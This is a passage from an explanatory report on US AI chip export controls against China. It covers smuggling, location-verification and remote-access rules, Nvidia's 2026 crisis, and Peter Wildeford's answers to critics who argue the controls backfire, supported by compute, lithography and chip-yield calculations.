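China also gets American chips outside licensed sales. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 report for CNAS that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that recent news suggested "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology had reached China through smuggling and loopholes.

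In early 2026 Wildeford published Grunewald's guest post on paying whistleblowers to report export violations. Whistleblowers could help because the best evidence is inside the companies that resell the chips. The Securities and Exchange Commission already gives people who report financial fraud a share of the resulting penalties. The proposed Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would set up a similar programme for chips, open to informants anywhere in the world. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, says this would let BIS crowdsource its intelligence. BIS would still need people to investigate the tips, and ARI also wants Congress to give BIS more money. The argument is Grunewald's, though Wildeford's decision to publish it suggests he sympathises with the proposal.

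In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act, the location-checking bill that Mark Beall endorsed. It would require manufacturers to build technical safeguards into their chips, according to FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026).

Location checks could work by timing how long a chip takes to reply to a server at a known place. The server sends a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler could delay a reply but not speed it up, so a chip moved from Singapore to Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least about 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

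The method fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another machine near the server. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises a similar objection to the draft bill, which does not specify what happens if the secure part of the chip is compromised or users fake its signals. CSIS also fears that foreign customers will lose trust in American technology. Key extraction is a less serious problem than it sounds, because extracting keys from thousands of chips is much harder than relabelling crates. The loss of trust is harder to dismiss, since buyers may suspect that a chip that reports its location can do other things too.

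### Remote access and the defence bill

When a Chinese company rents chips in a country such as Malaysia, the chips never enter China, so the older rules don't count the rental as an export to China. In April 2025, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Remote Access Security Act, the other bill that Beall backed, according to Export Compliance Daily.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring companies to get licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Tang (2026), in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, describes the rule as an attempt to stop China from using American technology in overseas data centres. It took effect on November 19. The rule addressed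 a problem the administration had left open when it rescinded the Diffusion Rule, which would have limited the same trade by capping the number of chips in Malaysia.

Parekh (2026), who writes a newsletter on the AI business, defends the old arrangement, saying that the Malaysian route was legal by design and that the US government had good reasons for choosing it. Rental has a clear advantage over sales because Washington can cut off a Chinese customer in Malaysia, as it has now done, but cannot take back an H200 that is already in Shenzhen. The new rule may have a large effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

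The rule came out during a crisis at Nvidia. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive that month after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Huang disputes. The board reinstated him on November 23, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). Much of the criticism concerned enforcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to know who at Nvidia had been aware of possible compliance failures. Public Citizen's *TIMELINE* accuses Lutnick's Commerce Department of mishandling the smuggling. Huang told the Senate on December 3 that computers with Nvidia chips were probably being smuggled, but a Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

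Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, urge lawmakers to use the moment to close loopholes. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) see the affair as a pretext, because Washington wanted tighter controls long before Huang resigned. They are right about the timing, since The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache* reports that White House officials were already giving congressional staff feedback on new controls in late October. But the earlier proposals responded to smuggling and remote access, which were problems regardless of what happened to Huang.

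Congress could put several of these proposals into its annual defence bill. In *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, ARI welcomes a Senate version that includes the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would tighten the policy on selling advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict access to chipmaking equipment. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) reports growing Republican support for tighter rules. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics thinks the scrutiny of Nvidia has made tighter rules more likely, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls* (2026).

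Wildeford does not appear to have commented in the press on the remote access rule, Nvidia's crisis or the defence bill. Congress was still considering the chip measures on December 3. The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) that members were then waiting to hear whether Trump would accept them.

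## How does he answer the argument that export controls backfire?

Critics of the controls argue that Chinese developers build excellent models anyway, that the restrictions give Chinese chipmakers a protected market, and that American companies lose money and influence by staying out of China. Wildeford has said most about the first two. In his fullest answer, a 2025 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he calls the controls "reasonably effective (albeit imperfect)" and says they leave China at a significant disadvantage in AI for a decade or more.

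### Do good Chinese models show that the controls failed?

Aaron Ginn, co-founder of the AI server company Hydra Host, thinks export controls backfire. In *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, published in The Wall Street Journal on August 5, Ginn (2025) pointed to GLM-4.5, a model the Chinese company Z.ai had released the week before. By his account, it matched or beat Western models at coding, reasoning and tool use, at 13% of DeepSeek's price. It ran on eight Nvidia H20s, about half the hardware DeepSeek needed.

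In an interview a few days later, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Aaron Ginn* (2025), Ginn said controls could have this effect because weak chips had forced Chinese engineers to become the best in the world at efficiency, while American developers had less reason to cut the cost of running their models. On August 15 Nvidia wrote that Ginn "gets it right" and that the H20 controls had "only stifled U.S. economic and technology leadership", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn't stop China's AI progress* (2025).

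The day after the op-ed, Wildeford (2025) published *Z.ai and Huawei aren't defeating US export controls* in The Power Law. Ginn's example poorly supports his argument, because the H20 is an American chip that Washington had let China buy for more than a year. It shows that Chinese developers make good use of the chips they can get, which is also a reason to sell them fewer.

Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight for each piece of text. GLM-4.5 uses 32 billion of its 355 billion weights at a time, and Z.ai trained it on 23 trillion pieces of text, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. That gives:

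6 × 32 billion × 23 trillion ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations

An H20 can perform at most 148 trillion operations a second. At 40% of that speed, eight of them would need almost 300 years to train GLM-4.5, and ten thousand would need about three months.

Wildeford had made the same argument about DeepSeek in January 2025, when its R1 model alarmed investors. He wrote in *Ten Takes on DeepSeek* that R1 cost more than $6 million and didn't show that US export controls had failed. The $6 million figure comes from DeepSeek's paper on V3, the model R1 was built on. The paper reports 2.79 million hours on H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, or about $5.6 million. This covers the final training run but not the research and experiments before it.

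The H800 remained legal until October 2023. Heim and Huang say in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* that real restrictions on AI chips began only then, so it was too early to call them ineffective. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) adds that DeepSeek benefited from smuggling, poor oversight of chipmakers such as TSMC, and slow rule updates, which gave companies time to stockpile chips.

DeepSeek's founder has named the chip controls as his company's biggest constraint. Wildeford cites this, as does CNAS's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), a reply to Ginn that calls the controls a "speed bump" rather than a brick wall. The founder's statement is good evidence that the controls hurt, since he had no reason to make American policy look effective. Even Chatham House, which credits DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic training data, accepts that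 the controls limit Chinese companies' compute.

By late 2026 it was harder to argue that it was too early to judge the controls. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) estimated from benchmark scores that on December 3 the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American model with downloadable weights was about six months behind.

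A three-month gap is smaller than Wildeford's emphasis on compute would suggest. He writes of keeping a ten-to-one advantage over China. The compute needed for a leading training run has grown about 4.2 times a year, so if a model's quality depended on compute alone, a tenfold advantage would be worth:

log 10 ÷ log 4.2 ≈ 1.6 years

By the same formula, a three-month lead corresponds to only 1.4 times as much compute. Chinese developers are probably making up most of the difference with more efficient methods and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). American companies also use much of their compute to serve customers, so their training runs don't reflect the whole national advantage.

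The real gap may be larger than three months. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it was six to seven months in cybersecurity, and American companies have stronger models that they have not released. *WSJ Article Claiming China Has Matched Anthropic Is Obvious*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, disputes a report that Chinese models had caught up at finding security flaws. According to the post, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 can find most of the same flaws as Anthropic's Mythos, but only if someone first points it to the right part of the code. Wildeford (2025) acknowledged on Bluesky in November 2025 that such comparisons are difficult, because it is hard to account for both Chinese companies exaggerating their scores and outside testers failing to set up the models properly.

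He also argues that with ten times as much compute, the United States could run ten times as many AI agents as China, even if the two countries' models were equally good. Benchmarks don't measure this advantage. But ten to one is generous, since the Epoch AI shares he repeated in September 2025 give a ratio of five to one.

One of his claims has held up less well. In the 2025 comment he wrote that DeepSeek had been trying all year to train a model on Huawei chips and had not succeeded. DeepSeek's next major model, V4, runs on Chinese chips, and the company reportedly trained it on a mix of Nvidia H800s and Huawei 910Cs, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. Z.ai says it trained the whole GLM-5 family on about 100,000 Huawei 910Bs and no Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai free GLM-5.2 tops the open-weight AI rankings on all-Huawei silicon*. GLM-5.2 scored 81 on a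 test of command-line work, against 85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 84 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Some observers doubt this because Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5 mentioned Huawei chips only for running the model, but the claim is plausible. By the rule of thumb above, GLM-5 took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A 910B can perform roughly 320 trillion operations a second, so 100,000 of them could do the work in just over a week at 30% of full speed. If Z.ai is telling the truth, China can already train a strong model without American chips, and the shortage instead limits how many experiments its developers can run and how many users they can serve.

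Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, developed the best Chinese model in Raschka's comparison. It reportedly expects a slowdown if it loses the American chips it uses overseas, so it still seems to need them. Its model is therefore weak evidence that China can do without American chips.

### Do the controls build up China's chip industry?

Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* argues that export controls do backfire. Nvidia used to dominate the Chinese market, and Chinese developers wrote their software for its chips. Once they could no longer count on American supplies, they turned to Huawei, which used the extra sales to pay for research and more production. Huawei executives have publicly acknowledged that US policy played a part.

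Huawei's phone business is a precedent. According to Brookings' *Ball game's over*, Huawei responded to being cut off from American technology by developing its own, and in 2023 it released a competitive phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC.

Wildeford concedes part of this argument. He thinks China can probably catch up significantly in chip manufacturing after 2035 but is much less likely to do so earlier, and he defends the controls mainly for what they achieve between 2025 and 2035. The chip analyst Dylan Patel has a similar view of the timing but is more pessimistic about the result. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, quotes him as saying that "China will win because of these restrictions long-term", unless AI has a large effect soon.

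The disagreement is largely about when AI will matter most. In November 2025 Wildeford gave a 90% range of 4 to 20 years for AI to automate science, or roughly 2029 to 2045. Much of that range falls after he expects China to be catching up. He argues that an early lead could last, because better AI helps design better chips, compilers and cooling systems. This is plausible, but the same effect would also help China if its models stay only a few months behind.

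#### Why Chinese production is limited

The main obstacle is lithography. The smallest feature a machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

feature size = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and k depends on the process, with 0.3 a good value. The machines that SMIC uses work with light of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, while the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that China cannot buy use 13.5 nanometres and 0.33:

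Older machines: 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 43 nanometres

EUV machines: 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 12 nanometres

SMIC gets below 43 nanometres with multipatterning, but each extra printing of a layer takes time and adds another chance for dirt or a slight misalignment to ruin the chip. This matters a lot for AI chips because they are large. If defects are scattered at random, the share of working chips is about e^(−area × defects per unit of area). For a chip of 6.5 square centimetres, 52% work at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, and 27% work at 0.2. With twice as many defects, SMIC has to process almost twice as many wafers to get the same number of working chips.

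Memory is the other constraint. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) called high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the bottleneck. They expected CXMT, China's leading memory maker, to produce about two million HBM stacks in 2026. Each of Huawei's 910C chips needs eight stacks, so that would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips.

Forecasts of Huawei's output differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn 2026) reports that by May 2026 Huawei was targeting 750,000 of a newer chip, the 950PR. A company's targets are weaker evidence than its deliveries, and past output overstates what China can make alone. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls,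 and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites officials who said that TSMC had made more than two million processors for Huawei's AI chips, despite the controls.

Even if Huawei meets its target, it will be far behind. The 950PR has a total processing performance of about 8,000, half that of an H200. The 890,000 H200s that US rules would allow China to buy therefore have more than twice the processing power of 750,000 950PRs. This supports Wildeford's view that China's own chip production does not justify selling it better chips.

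The 950PR also scores lower than the 910C, which combines two processors. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former National Security Council official Chris McGuire argues that Huawei has probably stalled at 7 nanometres. Feith told senators that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Both men support the controls, but they rely heavily on the two companies' published roadmaps.

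#### Why chip controls depend on equipment controls

If China could buy EUV machines, it could eventually make the chips that the US bars it from buying. Chip controls can affect Chinese models within a year or two. Equipment controls take longer because a chipmaker has to install the machines and learn to use them before it makes any chips, so they matter more towards the end of Wildeford's ten-year window.

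Wildeford expects Chinese chips to remain worse and scarcer because China "lacks the relevant chipmaking equipment and likely will for some time". He notes that EUV lithography took decades to develop, and that TSMC's lead over SMIC has arguably grown over the past decade despite massive Chinese investment. In the comment, he says he has ideas for strengthening the chip controls, but he doesn't list them or propose new rules for equipment.

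The existing equipment rules have large gaps. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes two SMIC factories joined by a bridge with an automated track that carries wafers between them, and argues that they are in practice a single factory. One is on the Entity List because it makes advanced chips, but the other can import equipment because it officially makes only older chips.

Wildeford's critics also come closest to agreeing with him on equipment. Ginn thinks it reasonable to keep advanced lithography machines from China. They cost around $200 million each, are enormous, and come from very few suppliers, which makes them much easier to track than chips. ICLE notes that other sceptics of chip controls want tighter equipment controls too.

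China is working on its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype that generates EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. McGuire discusses the reports in CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire*. If the first working chip came in 2030, mass production would still be years away, so Wildeford's date of 2035 is reasonable but not especially cautious.

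### Would selling chips keep China on American technology?

Nvidia's argument is about software as much as chips. Developers program its chips with CUDA, its programming platform, and would have to replace years of code and experience if they switched to Huawei. By this argument, refusing to sell Nvidia chips in China gives developers a reason to switch, when continued sales would give them a reason to stay. The company says that America's technology "must remain the global standard" if the country is to win the AI race.

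Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* explains how the Trump administration turned this into policy. A fixed limit on chip performance gives Huawei the whole Chinese market as soon as it can make a chip that exceeds the limit. The administration wanted to raise the limit over time so that Huawei would always face a competitor.

Wildeford would rather have China depend on American AI than on American chips. He argues that if the United States controls the supply of chips, other countries are more likely to get their AI from American companies, and that AI could "remain on US cloud under US control". Washington could then cut customers off, as with overseas rentals. But the approach would work poorly in China, where companies mostly use Chinese models and American developers restrict access to theirs.

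Beijing's actions have weakened Nvidia's case more than Wildeford's arguments have. *China Gets Closer to Finding Its Own Nvidia* (Ren, 2025) reports that in August 2025 Beijing told technology companies to stop buying H20s because of security concerns. DeepSeek had just adapted its V3 model to the next generation of Chinese chips. In September regulators reportedly banned purchases of another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and Beijing later blocked imports of the H200. Selling chips to keep Chinese companies dependent on them cannot work if Beijing sees the danger and forbids the purchases.

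CSET (2025) suggested other explanations for the bans. Beijing might be confident in its own chips, or it might be holding out for better American ones, such as the B30A. Transformer's *Don’t fall for China’s chip propaganda* points out that the September announcements came just before a call between Trump and Xi, and that few Chinese companies had wanted the RTX Pro 6000D. If Beijing was bargaining, it might still accept dependence on a good enough chip. Nvidia's plan would then be more workable, but it would require selling China the chips that Wildeford most wants to withhold.

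The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, emphasises lost revenue. Chip companies pay for research out of current sales, so losing a large market could leave them with weaker products later. Nvidia did lose money, taking a charge of $4.5 billion after the government restricted the H20 in April 2025. But it could have lost every Chinese customer without cutting research. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, it earned about $17 billion of its $130 billion revenue in China, spent $13 billion on research and made a profit of $73 billion. And while its chips are scarce, it can sell many of those it withholds from China to other customers.

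The argument is stronger for companies that make chipmaking equipment. Applied Materials, one of the largest, earned 37% of its revenue in China in its 2024 financial year, and its profits are much smaller than Nvidia's. So lost revenue is a better objection to the equipment controls, which Ginn accepts, than to the chip controls he wants to lift.

### Which of his claims could turn out to be wrong?

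Beijing set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the Biden administration's rules, so it would have supported Huawei and SMIC even without the controls. The controls probably increased demand for the two companies' products, but nobody can tell how much of their growth would have happened anyway.

The 2025 loosening of export controls offers weak evidence against the idea that selling chips to China slows its efforts to replace them. The Institute for Security and Technology found that H200 sales would help Chinese developers but did not appear to change China's drive to make its own chips. The evidence is weak because Chinese planners who expect Washington to tighten the rules again would keep building even while they could buy.

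Some of Wildeford's claims are specific enough to check. He would be wrong about manufacturing if China were mass-producing chips close to TSMC's best by the early 2030s. Researchers can check the ten-to-one advantage he claims by estimating how many chips each country has, although smuggling and overseas rentals make the Chinese figure uncertain. His claim that the controls create a "structural advantage" is much harder to test, because he does not say how large the advantage must be or how to recognise it.

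The rule on overseas data centres may provide evidence sooner. If BIS enforces it and Moonshot still releases major models as often as before, compute matters less than Wildeford thinks. If releases slow, as the company reportedly expects, that would be some of the best evidence yet that the controls work.
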